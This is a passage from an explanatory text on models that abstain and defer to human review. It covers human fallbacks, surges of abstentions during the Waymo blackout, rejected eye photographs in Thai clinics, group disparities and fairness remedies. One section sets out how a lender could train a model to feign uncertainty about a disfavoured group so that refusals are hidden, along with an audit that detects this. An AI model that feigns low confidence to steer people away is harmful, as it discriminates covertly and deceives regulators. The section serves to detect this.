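| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages in the paper.)

Bondi and colleagues suspect that people who knew the model had abstained expected a hard picture and concentrated more. They didn't measure how long anyone looked, so this is a guess.

Showing people the model's guess hurt their accuracy because they followed it most when they were unsure. A wrong guess lowered accuracy by 8.7 points compared with no message, while a right one raised it by only 5.1. Most people already agreed with the model on pictures it got right, so seeing its guess could correct few answers. When the message contained only a wrong guess, people were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance.

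Kompa and colleagues favoured showing doctors an uncertain answer along with a warning. The wildlife experiment casts doubt on this idea, because people who saw both did about as well as people who saw neither. But Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for other data or for experts, and a doctor can often learn more from a risk figure than a volunteer can from the answer "no animal".

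The same kind of message helped with animals but caused missed treatments in the hospital cases. One likely reason is that the wildlife task had a single question, so when the model abstained, nothing else on the screen could distract people, whereas the clinicians saw a gap next to two other predictions. A designer could try hiding all three until the clinician has recorded an opinion on each, although neither experiment tested this.

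The wording could also be more explicit than "the model defers to you", such as "The model has not assessed this patient for pneumonia. This is not evidence for or against pneumonia." I wouldn't rely on wording alone, because the survey form already asked clinicians to rate the likelihood of all three conditions, and they still missed more. A hospital can test two or three versions on its own staff with old cases. It should count missed treatments separately, since overall accuracy would barely have shown the problem.

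The fallback's average accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy on abstained cases. Individual volunteers on the Serengeti project were right about 96% of the time on a broader set of pictures. In the experiment, when people didn't see the model's guess, they were right on 66% of the pictures the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Some pictures are hard for both people and the model, such as those where the animal is only a few grey pixels on the horizon.

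### When many cases become unfamiliar at once

In both experiments, people had unlimited time and no queue of cases. The Serengeti researchers set the abstention rate at 1%. They estimated that checking the abstained pictures would take a person at most three hours a month, compared with 302 hours for checking every picture. The workload is manageable as long as the abstention rate stays at 1%.

An unusual event can make many inputs unfamiliar for the same reason, so the model abstains on all of them together. These are correlated abstentions. Suppose a new disease raises the unfamiliar share in the 10,000-scan example from 10% to 40%. At the same abstention rates as before, the model abstains on

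6,000 × 5% + 4,000 × 80% = 3,500

scans instead of 1,250. The threshold hasn't moved, and the staff have nearly three times as much to read.

Suppose 100 scans arrive each day and the radiologists can read 20 of those on which the model abstains. Before the outbreak, the model abstains on an average of 12.5 scans a day, so the radiologists have time for 7.5 more. During the outbreak, it abstains on 35 a day, and the queue grows by 15 a day. After 30 days, 450 scans are waiting, which is more than three weeks of reading. When the outbreak ends, the radiologists again have only 7.5 spare readings a day, so clearing the backlog takes another 60 days.

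Ordinary variation would not lead anyone to expect a surge like this. If each scan independently had a 12.5% chance of abstention, the daily number would have a standard deviation of about 3.3, and a day with 35 would almost never happen. This also makes it easy to set an alarm. An alarm set at 23 abstentions a day will rarely go off by chance and will almost certainly go off on the first day of the outbreak.

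Each abstention prevents about 0.28 model errors on average during the outbreak, up from 0.21, so lowering the threshold to clear the queue is riskier than before. If the hospital can tell the two kinds of scan apart, it should first let the model answer the 300 familiar ones it would have withheld. This would save 300 readings and add about 12 errors, compared with about 90 if the model answered 300 unfamiliar scans instead.

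### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from that week, a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

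The company had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. By December its fleet was much larger, and one blackout could affect hundreds of cars at once.

Waymo (2026) filed a timeline with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. The first lights went out around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number. Each car waits until somebody answers its request, so some cars stood still at junctions. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended service and sped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

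Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figure overstates the effect of unanswered requests. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That suggests many of the cars could have crossed safely without help, although according to the filing, only an expert review of each stop could show whether help was necessary.

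The remaining stops still caused serious harm. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" of stalled cars obstructing first responders at a regulator's conference in January. The city held its own hearing on 2 March. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

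The blackout overloaded both the queue for cars and the hotline that city staff used to report them. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called the hearing, contrasted this with the 30 seconds the law requires.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all 70 had been on duty and working only on the blackout, each would have had about 12 cars. At the hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars or to say when it would have more capacity.

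### Planning for the peak

Waymo has since made changes that reduce the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's Chinmay Jain said at the hearing that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also described more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

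Marking the region works because correlated abstentions share a cause, so one answer from a person can settle hundreds of requests. A hospital may be able to do the same. If the model abstains on everything from a new scanner because the scanner saves images in a different format, one engineer can fix the format problem while the radiologists read only the urgent scans. But a wrong answer also applies to every case at once. When Waymo's cars stop asking for confirmation at dark junctions, their safety there depends on how often the remote workers used to catch a mistake.

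Some events have no single answer that covers every case. In an outbreak of a new disease, somebody has to read each scan, so the hospital needs extra readers. It could train doctors from other departments and have them read ordinary scans regularly to keep up their skills. It could also postpone non-urgent screening. Waymo similarly suspended its service, but only after requests had been building up for almost an hour. An operator should decide beforehand how long a queue justifies such a step, because during the event there will be reasons to delay, such as the utility's estimates of when power would return, which proved too optimistic.

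The event that causes the abstentions can also disable the fallback. The blackout hit Waymo's own facilities, so the company started sending cars back to the depot at about 3 pm. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if the blackout had also brought down wireless communications, the cars couldn't have received any help. Tesla's cars in the city had human drivers on board, and Elon Musk said the outage didn't affect them, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). A driver in each car costs far more than a shared pool of remote workers, but other cars can't take up that driver's time.

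Outside experts mostly wanted regulators to check this in advance. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators need rules for remote assistance. Two months before the blackout, Smith and Matthew Wansley had proposed requiring robotaxi companies to join simulated emergencies. A hospital can run a simpler test by feeding the model a month of scans, 40% of them from a held-out source, at the rate scans normally arrive, and measuring how long the queue for human review gets.

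### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

A fallback can fail even when there is no emergency if patients have to do too much each time the model abstains. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses in eleven Thai clinics use a Google system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Nurses had previously sent the photographs to a specialist and could wait ten weeks for a result, whereas the new system could provide one in less than ten minutes.

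Google had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the *MIT Technology Review* article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and they were frustrated when the system rejected images in which they could see no sign of disease.

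Referrals are a heavy burden in Thailand, although rejecting a blurred photograph is sensible and the threshold may have been right for the laboratory. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that the country has 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, most of whom live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. The health ministry wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. If a fifth of those screened needed a referral because of a bad photograph, that would be 540,000 visits a year, or 360 per ophthalmologist, in addition to referrals for detected disease.

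The researchers changed the fallback during the study. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images together with the patient's records, and patients travelled only if the specialist thought they should. The model abstained as before, but each abstention now took a few minutes of a specialist's time, and far fewer patients lost a day's work. Better lighting would presumably have helped too, at very little cost.

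In a larger Thai trial, reported in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, specialists reread every image as a safety measure. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred because of eye disease, poor eyesight or an image the system couldn't grade.

Not all referred patients attend their appointments. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* cites a trial in Rwanda in which 39.6% of referred patients attended when they had to wait for a human grader's result, and 51.5% attended when an AI-supported system gave them the result immediately. The earlier list of the drawbacks of abstaining assumed that one patient in ten would never get a second reading. If Thai patients with rejected photographs attended at the same rate as the Rwandan patients who got immediate results, nearly half would never get one.

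These losses are easy to overlook because many studies leave the rejected images out of their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review that found about 31 such studies of AI eye screening in poorer countries. A system can look very accurate in such a study even if a fifth of its patients get no result.

### When nobody answers

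Every fallback will sometimes fail to respond, so the designer needs a default for that case. Let q be the probability that nobody answers in time and D the harm done by the default, on the same scale as α. With g again the fallback's own chance of error, an abstention costs on average

(1 − q)(α + g) + qD.

Suppose α + g is 0.1 and D is 0.6. If somebody always answers, the expected loss from abstaining is 0.1, so the model should abstain on a case where it has a 20% chance of being wrong. If half the requests go unanswered, the expected loss rises to 0.35, and the model should answer that case. With a safer default, where D is 0.15, the expected loss from abstaining is only 0.125 even when half the requests go unanswered, so the model should abstain.

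A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop, which does little harm at the kerb but can hold up an ambulance in the middle of a junction. Smith has argued for years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. In Smith's view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches such a state while it waits for help belongs at level 4, where the system must cope without a human driver. One that pauses in a traffic lane where a human wouldn't is arguably only level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over.

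Waymo had a better default, pulling over and parking, but it ordered the fleet to do this only after the junctions had begun to fill up. A car could instead look for a place to park, without needing a connection, once a request has gone unanswered for a set time. That wouldn't always work in a gridlocked street. Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so the order in which the company frees them also matters.

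When a model abstains on a scan in a hospital, often nothing happens by default. The scan waits in a list, the patient hears nothing, and after a while everyone assumes the result was normal. This is the most dangerous default for a patient with sepsis, and the easiest to create by accident. The hospital should set a deadline for each kind of case, an hour for some and a week for others, and name the doctor to call when it passes. Until someone reads the scan, the record should show "not yet read" in place of the result.

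## Checking which groups bear the errors and the abstentions

Abstention can harm a group of people in two ways. More of the answers the model gives for the group may be wrong, which lowers the group's selective accuracy. The model may also answer for fewer of the group's members, which lowers the group's coverage and sends more of them to the fallback. Suppose a model answers for 80% of men and 80% of women, but 96% of its answers for men are right and only 80% of its answers for women are. A check on coverage alone would miss the difference in accuracy. If the model were instead right 96% of the time for both groups but answered for 80% of men and only 40% of women, a check on selective accuracy alone would miss the difference in coverage.

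### When the average improves and one group loses

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five datasets where models were known to rely on a misleading cue. They grouped the examples by combination of correct answer and cue, trained models as usual to minimise average loss, and had them abstain when the highest class probability was low.

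| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this celebrity blond? | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | A chest drain or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Mixed |
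| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. But on CelebA, where the worst group was usually blond men (1,387 of 162,770 training photos), the more confident the model was about a member of that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, every group's accuracy improved. When the model answered only half the inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 percentage points to 20. Computing the confidence score with dropout gave similar results.

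The chest X-rays show why this matters in a hospital. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. A model can therefore get most of its training cases right by detecting the tube instead of the fluid. Jones and colleagues strengthened this cue by choosing training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them. Performance was worst for patients who had fluid but no device. This group includes people who have not yet been diagnosed or treated, the patients a screening model most needs to find. A model that relies on tubes becomes more confident that there is no fluid when there is no tube, so it may miss the fluid in these patients with high confidence.

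The hospital can't fix this with a stricter threshold for the worst group, because it would need the diagnosis to know which patients are in that group. It could set a stricter threshold for everyone without a drain, but many of the extra abstentions would then be for patients with no fluid.

Jones and colleagues also asked how the worst group would have fared if the benefits of abstaining had been spread evenly. For each threshold, they built a group-agnostic reference that gives as many right and wrong answers as the real model, but picks them at random from all the model's right and wrong answers, regardless of group. The real models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

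### Why confident mistakes collect in one group

Jones and colleagues define the margin as the model's confidence in its answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. It is called the signed margin here, because "margin" has so far meant the gap between the two highest logits. With two labels, they measure confidence as ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the highest class probability. This is 0 when p is 50% and 1 when p is about 88%.

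At a threshold τ, the model answers correctly when the signed margin is at least τ, answers wrongly when it is at most −τ, and abstains in between. If F(t) is the share of a group's cases with a signed margin of at most t, the group's selective accuracy is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)).

Suppose the signed margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different means, and the threshold is 1.

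| | Group A, mean 1 | Group B, mean −0.3 | Group C, mean 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering everything | 84% | 38% | 62% |
| Coverage | 52% | 34% | 34% |
| Right answers given, as a share of the group | 50% | 10% | 24% |
| Wrong answers given, as a share of the group | 2% | 24% | 10% |
| Selective accuracy | 96% | 29% | 71% |

Abstaining helps groups A and C but harms group B. The model's confidence has exactly the same distribution in B and C, so no amount of unlabelled data could show which of the two groups abstaining harms.

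Overall accuracy can rise even when abstention harms one group. If 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, while group B's share of all errors grows from 30% to 54%. Under the group-agnostic reference, group B's selective accuracy would have been 62%, more than twice its actual value.

Jones and colleagues proved that this pattern is general under two conditions. The distribution of signed margins must be symmetric, and the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function F must be concave below the mean, which they call left-log-concavity. Normal and uniform distributions have this property, as do symmetric mixtures of two normal distributions. Under these conditions, raising the threshold never lowers a group's selective accuracy if its accuracy without abstentions was at least 50%, and never raises it if that accuracy was lower. When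 the mean is above zero, the wrong answers lie further out in the tail than the right ones, where the tail thins out faster, so a higher threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers. When the mean is below zero, the right answers lie further out, so a higher threshold removes a larger share of them.

The result also covers some skewed distributions. If accuracy rises with the threshold for a symmetric distribution, it still rises after a skew towards confident correct answers, and if it falls, it still falls after a skew towards confident errors. But a group that starts above 50% accuracy can still lose accuracy as the model abstains more. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50%, and their accuracy first rose and then fell as coverage dropped. Their distributions were skewed towards confident errors, and the theorem doesn't cover that skew when accuracy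 starts above 50%.

A group can also gain from abstention and still fall behind the group-agnostic reference. If two groups' signed margins have the same log-concave shape (a normal curve, for example) and one is shifted lower, the lower group does no better than the reference at any threshold. The difficulty starts with the first few abstentions, which remove answers with almost no confidence, about half of them right. To keep up with the reference at this stage, a group with twice the error rate of the others needs at least twice their density of such answers. Group C makes 2.4 times as many errors as group A but has only 1.6 times the density of these answers.

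### Who gets fewer answers

Coverage gaps between groups depend heavily on the confidence score. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, compared two scores that take little compute, using three models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions. They set each threshold so that the model answered about 80% of images. When the score was the gap between the two highest logits, one of the models, LAION CLIP, answered 82% of the Waterbirds images overall but only 60% in the least-covered group. When the score was the highest logit alone, it answered 80% overall and 76% in the least-covered group. The other two models showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

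A forest behind a waterbird makes "landbird" a better match, which narrows the gap between the two highest logits. Sahoo and colleagues checked this by pasting the same birds onto different backgrounds. Switching between land and water changed this gap 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. The highest logit was less sensitive to the background, but using it raised the overall error rate among answers by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

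This trade-off was poor on NICO++, a set of everyday objects photographed in six contexts. The highest logit narrowed the coverage gap for two of the three models, by 2.6 and 4.3 points, but raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points for all three. A team that chooses a score because it gives even coverage on one dataset can't assume it will do as well on another.

Abstaining at random would give every group the same coverage, so equal coverage alone proves little. Sahoo and colleagues therefore mixed varying amounts of random noise into the score and tested whether the highest logit gave a better combination of coverage gap and error rate than the noisy scores. It did on Waterbirds, but on NICO++ with OpenAI's version of CLIP, adding noise worked at least as well.

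They also proved that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of the group. Equal coverage therefore conflicts with the ideal score from Chow's rule, which is each answer's true chance of being right. The average of that score within a group equals the model's accuracy on the group, so a group with harder cases would have lower scores and get fewer answers. Some gaps in coverage thus arise when abstention works as intended, and the harm they cause depends on the fallback.

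The same experiments reproduced the result from 2020. When OpenAI's model was given only "waterbird" and "landbird" as text descriptions, with the difference between the logits as the score, lowering the target coverage from 90% to 70% cut the overall error rate from 28% to 25% but raised the worst group's from 57% to 61%. The groups here are backgrounds, and Sahoo and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about people from them.

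When a model makes predictions about people, it may abstain more often on minorities because they are spread thinly across the data. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) divided the people in Adult, a dataset for predicting income, into sets that matched on every recorded characteristic. They found 37% of the non-white people in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. They argue that a model with a confidence threshold abstains most on these small sets, because it has less data on them and is therefore less confident. They didn't measure this, and it won't hold for every model. For example, blond men were the smallest group in CelebA, and the model was confidently wrong about many of them.

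O'Neill and Costello's own classifier abstains for a different reason. If 51 of 100 identical people have a high income, the data rule out both "everyone does" and "nobody does", so it abstains. If 3 of 6 do, the data can't rule out either, so it picks an answer that fits the larger groups those six belong to. This keeps small groups from losing coverage. But the classifier then abstains on ambiguous cases and answers for the people it has the least data on, which is risky for unfamiliar inputs. It also abstained on half of the Adult dataset. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, it was right for 78% of the people it answered for, about nine points better than the best ordinary model. However, they built and tested it on the same 5,388 people, who fell into 1,485 sets of identical defendants, so we don't know how well it would do on new ones.

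### Remedies and their price

Training can bring groups' accuracies closer together before the model starts abstaining. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, whereas group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Jones and colleagues found that group DRO brought the groups' accuracies much closer together when the model answered everything. Abstaining then raised the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets, at nearly the rate of the group-agnostic reference, though small gaps from that reference remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

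The method requires someone to record the group of every training case, and it protects only the groups they thought to label. For the X-rays, someone has to note which of 112,100 images show a device. The model doesn't need the group at deployment, which helps when the group depends on the diagnosis.

**Training can aim for scores that mean the same thing in every group.** In 2021, Lee and colleagues proposed a training method that aims for sufficiency, which means that once the score is known, a person's group gives no further information about the right answer. A score of 0.9 then can't mean 90% accuracy for women and 40% for blond men. Shah and colleagues took a similar approach in 2022 for models that predict numbers. If higher scores mean more accurate answers to the same degree in every group, a stricter threshold removes each group's least reliable answers. This deals with the confident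 errors but leaves coverage unequal, because a group with harder cases still has lower scores.

*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method that lets the operator set each group's coverage, which is the share of its cases that the model answers. The method also requires *demographic parity* among the answers, meaning that the same share of them is "yes" in every group. Within those limits, it minimises the error rate. It adjusts an already trained model using only unlabelled cases, but it requires each person's group as an input when the model is in use, which the law may restrict.

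Abstention can equalize approval rates between groups without changing any of a model's answers. For example, a lender's model might approve 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another. Without abstention, equal approval rates require changing at least 20 answers, many of which were probably right. With coverage of 80% in both groups, the lender can instead withhold 20 approvals in the first group and 20 refusals in the second. The model then approves 30 of the 80 people it answers for in each group. In Schreuder and Chzhen's experiments, a moderate amount of abstention likewise let a classifier satisfy demographic parity without the usual loss of accuracy.

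In this example, if the staff who review the withheld cases agree with the model, they will approve all 20 in the first group and refuse all 20 in the second, and the approval rates will return to 50% and 30%. An audit of only the model's own answers would miss this gap and show equal approval rates. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their method assumes the fallback handles the withheld cases accurately and fairly.

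**A model can abstain when a decision looks unfair.** *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes IFAC, which adds a fairness check to the usual confidence check. IFAC looks for patterns such as a model predicting low incomes for black women in management much more often than for other people of the same age and occupation. When a prediction about someone fits such a pattern, IFAC compares the ten people most similar to them in a reference group, here white men, with the ten most similar outside it. If the share with a high income differs by more than 30 percentage points, IFAC treats the prediction as unfair. It sends confident but unfair predictions to a human, along with the comparison, and reverses unfair predictions made with low confidence.

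Lenders and colleagues tried this on US income data, with a target coverage of 80%. The model was right 78% of the time when it answered everything, 83% when it abstained on uncertainty alone, and 80% with IFAC. Abstaining on uncertainty alone made the model miss fewer high earners among white men and more in the other groups, which left a difference of 40 percentage points between white men and black women in the share missed. With IFAC, the largest difference between groups was 20 points. On data about reoffending, the improvement was smaller, and accuracy was the same as when abstaining on uncertainty alone.

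IFAC loses accuracy on the income data because it abstains on confident predictions, most of which match the records. Whether that loss is justified depends on what the reviewer does. In one example, a woman worked fewer hours than many of the white men in the comparison, so a reviewer might let the prediction stand. Another woman had the same hours and education as the men, so a reviewer might overrule the model. No real reviewers took part, so the benefit of review is untested.

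### Does abstaining make decisions fairer by itself?

Abstaining on uncertain cases probably does not reliably narrow the gap between groups in how often a model gives them the favourable answer. Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, used five datasets common in fairness research to test several ways of abstaining. Errors fell as the models abstained more, but the gap sometimes shrank and sometimes grew, much as it did when the models abstained at random.

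| Method, on US income data | Cases answered | Error rate | Difference in favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 100% | 22% | 18 points |
| Abstaining method with the fewest errors | 83% | 18% | 19 points |
| Model adjusted for equal rates | 100% | 23% | 3 points |

This is consistent with Schreuder and Chzhen's more hopeful result. Their method imposes equal rates and uses abstention to avoid losing accuracy as a result. The methods in the table abstain on uncertainty, and nothing in them makes the rates equal, so a team that wants a particular kind of fairness has to require it explicitly.

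Anyone checking a model for fairness also has to choose which rates to compare between groups. Two groups can receive favourable answers equally often even if the model is wrong more often for one of them. And if fluid is twice as common in one group of patients as in another, a hospital would not want its model to find it equally often in both. For diagnosis, the share of sick people missed in each group is usually a better measure. For loans or jobs, where the records may reflect past discrimination, there is a stronger case for comparing the rates of favourable answers.

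### Pretending to be uncertain

All of these gaps can arise by accident, but Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, consider a lender that creates one on purpose. Because refusing applicants from a disfavoured group could attract a regulator's attention, the lender makes the model output low confidence for them. It then sends them into a review so slow or demanding that many give up, which keeps the number of recorded refusals low.

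To build such a model, the lender trains it normally on examples outside the targeted group. For examples inside the group, the lender trains it towards probabilities that are nearly even but slightly favour the right label. With K labels, the target probability is ε + (1 − ε)/K for the right label and (1 − ε)/K for each of the others. With two labels and ε at 0.2, the targets are 60% and 40%, so a lender with a confidence threshold of 80% would abstain on almost the whole group.

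In a test on loan data, the manipulation targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements, about 2% of the cases. The model's accuracy stayed at about 94% for this group and at 92% overall.

The manipulation can be detected, because a model that is right 94% of the time shouldn't report a confidence of 60%. The proposed check sorts labelled reference cases into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. If they differ by more than a set tolerance in any band, the model fails. In the loan test, the difference in the targeted band was 11 points. It would be about 34 points for the targeted people alone, but the band presumably also contained applicants for whom low confidence was justified. An auditor who suspects that a particular group was targeted should therefore make the comparison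 within that group as well.

A dishonest lender could try to pass the check by showing the auditor a different model or made-up confidence figures. To prevent this, the check uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. The lender commits to one model and proves that the figures come from it, and the auditor learns only whether the lender passed. On a laptop, the proof for the loan model took 0.42 seconds per reference case, or seven minutes for a thousand. For a much larger model that predicts age from photographs of faces, the proof would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for a thousand, which would also require 1.3 terabytes of communication.

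Rabanser and colleagues point out that the check can miss the manipulation if the reference data contain few people from the targeted group. They also note that a model can be underconfident for reasons other than manipulation, so a failed check justifies an investigation but doesn't prove wrongdoing. A lender could also pass the check without manipulating its model and still make the review miserable for certain applicants. Detecting this requires tracking what happens to applicants after the model abstains.

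### An audit table

The table below combines these checks for an invented hospital that uses a model to find fluid around the lung. "Fallback right in time" is the share of cases the model abstained on that got a correct reading before the deadline. The last two columns show how many people in each group got a correct result in time, and how many would have gotten one if the model had answered for everyone.

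| Group | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Withheld answers that were right | Fallback right in time | Right result in time | If the model answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City patients under 80 | 80% | 96% | 66% | 85% | 94% | 90% |
| City patients over 80 | 50% | 96% | 64% | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| Rural patients | 50% | 96% | 94% | 54% | 75% | 95% |
| Patients with fluid but no drain | 80% | 70% | 50% | 85% | 73% | 66% |

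To fill in the table, the hospital needs the right diagnosis for a sample of cases from each group, including cases where the model abstained and patients who never came back for a reading. It should put the number of cases beside every percentage. Sahoo and colleagues don't report a group's error rate if the model answered fewer than 25 of its cases. That is a sensible minimum for reporting a rate, but far too few cases for a certificate. The hospital should also check some combinations of characteristics, such as rural patients over 80, because a problem in a combination may not show up in the rows for each characteristic.

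The model answers far less often for City patients over 80 than for younger ones, but abstaining still helps the older patients. The model would be wrong on about a third of the cases it abstains on, and the radiologists do better. The main drawback for these patients is the wait, so the hospital should record how long it is.

For patients with fluid but no drain, the problem is wrong answers. The model classifies 30% of those it answers for as having no fluid, and nobody looks at them again. A stricter threshold might raise this error rate if the wrong answers have high confidence scores. The hospital should plot the group's accuracy at several thresholds before it changes anything, and ask for a model trained with the drains labelled.

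The model withholds half of its answers for rural patients, although 94% of the withheld answers were right. This would be easy to miss in an ordinary report, because these patients' selective accuracy is as high as any other group's. The cause might be an older X-ray machine that lowers the score without affecting the answers, or somebody might have lowered the score deliberately. Either way, barely half of the patients the model abstains on get a correct reading in time. Until the hospital fixes the score or the fallback, more rural patients would get a correct result if the model never abstained on them.

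## Using abstentions to guide data collection

An audit can show which patients a model serves badly, but someone still has to pay for the data that would help them. Kalai and Kanade address this problem briefly in a theoretical paper, writing that abstaining can reduce errors on marginal groups or be unfair to them, and that it should not become an excuse for failing to collect representative data.

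### How abstention can hide a gap

Suppose a model reads scans from 10,000 patients, 200 of whom belong to a group that hardly appears in its training data. It is wrong on 30% of that group and on 4% of everyone else. The developer then adds a safeguard that abstains on 90% of the group, chosen at random.

| | Model answers everything | Model abstains on 90% of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the group | 60 | 6 |
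| Errors among everyone else | 392 | 392 |
| Group's share of all errors | 13% | 1.5% |
| Overall coverage | 100% | 98.2% |
| Errors removed by bringing the group's error rate down to 4% | 52 | 5 |

Before the safeguard was added, better data for this group would have removed 52 errors. Now it would remove about five, so a developer who wants to remove the most errors for the money will spend it on the other 9,800 patients. With coverage at 98% and selective accuracy at 96%, the developer will see no reason in the headline figures to do otherwise. Meanwhile, the hospital pays for 180 extra readings, and patients have to wait for them.

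Abstentions can also expose a gap in the training data. When a model that never abstains misses a patient's disease, often nobody finds out. An abstention leaves a record, and those 180 records show which kinds of patients are missing from the training data. The pressure to collect data remains if somebody reads the records and has a budget to act on them.

### Releasing a model only for the people it works for

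People can also decide in advance that a model won't answer for anyone in a certain group, which sets that group's coverage to zero. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) compares this with delaying the model until it works for everyone and with releasing it to everyone at once, and defends selective deployment for some diseases.

Their easier case is breast cancer. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a tool that predicts how patients will fare under different treatments, using data from almost a million women and no men. About 100 women get the disease for every man, and biological differences, including hormones, make it hard to apply the women's results to men. Men with breast cancer are already 35% more likely to die of it than women. Vandersluis and Savulescu still think the researchers were right to release the tool for women only.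 Doing so helps women now, leaves men no worse off, and spares them advice based on too little data. Withholding the tool from women would lower their care to the men's level without helping men.

Melanoma on dark skin looks like a similar case. In the United States it affects about 30 light-skinned patients for every dark-skinned one, and doctors tend to diagnose it later in dark-skinned patients. In 2021 Google released DermAssist, a phone app for skin conditions, to people of all skin tones in Europe. The underlying model was trained on 16,530 samples, of which 46 came from people with the darkest of six skin types, and validated on 4,146, of which one did. Many of the 26 conditions it covered had no example from this group. Even if the model got its one validation case right, the binomial bound described earlier would show only that its error rate for this group was below 95%.

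Google said it had gathered more data before the launch. There are no public figures on how the app performs in use, so Vandersluis and Savulescu don't claim that it harmed anyone. They ask what should happen if such an app helped light-skinned patients and harmed dark-skinned ones. They rule out releasing it to everyone, because that would mean accepting harm to one group in order to help another. They see a strong argument for offering it only to light-skinned patients while researchers urgently gather the missing data. But if the app only raised more false alarms on dark skin, and these got more people to a specialist in time, they would release it to everyone with separate accuracy figures for each group.

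### Objections to selective deployment

One objection is that making people wait for fair treatment is itself unjust, especially if they have already suffered discrimination in medicine. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that a strict ban on serving one group first would take the Cambridge tool away from tens of thousands of women because a few men can't use it. They adopt the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that benefits to worse-off people deserve extra but not unlimited weight. This is a good argument against a strict ban, but it doesn't settle how much extra weight benefits to dark-skinned patients should get.

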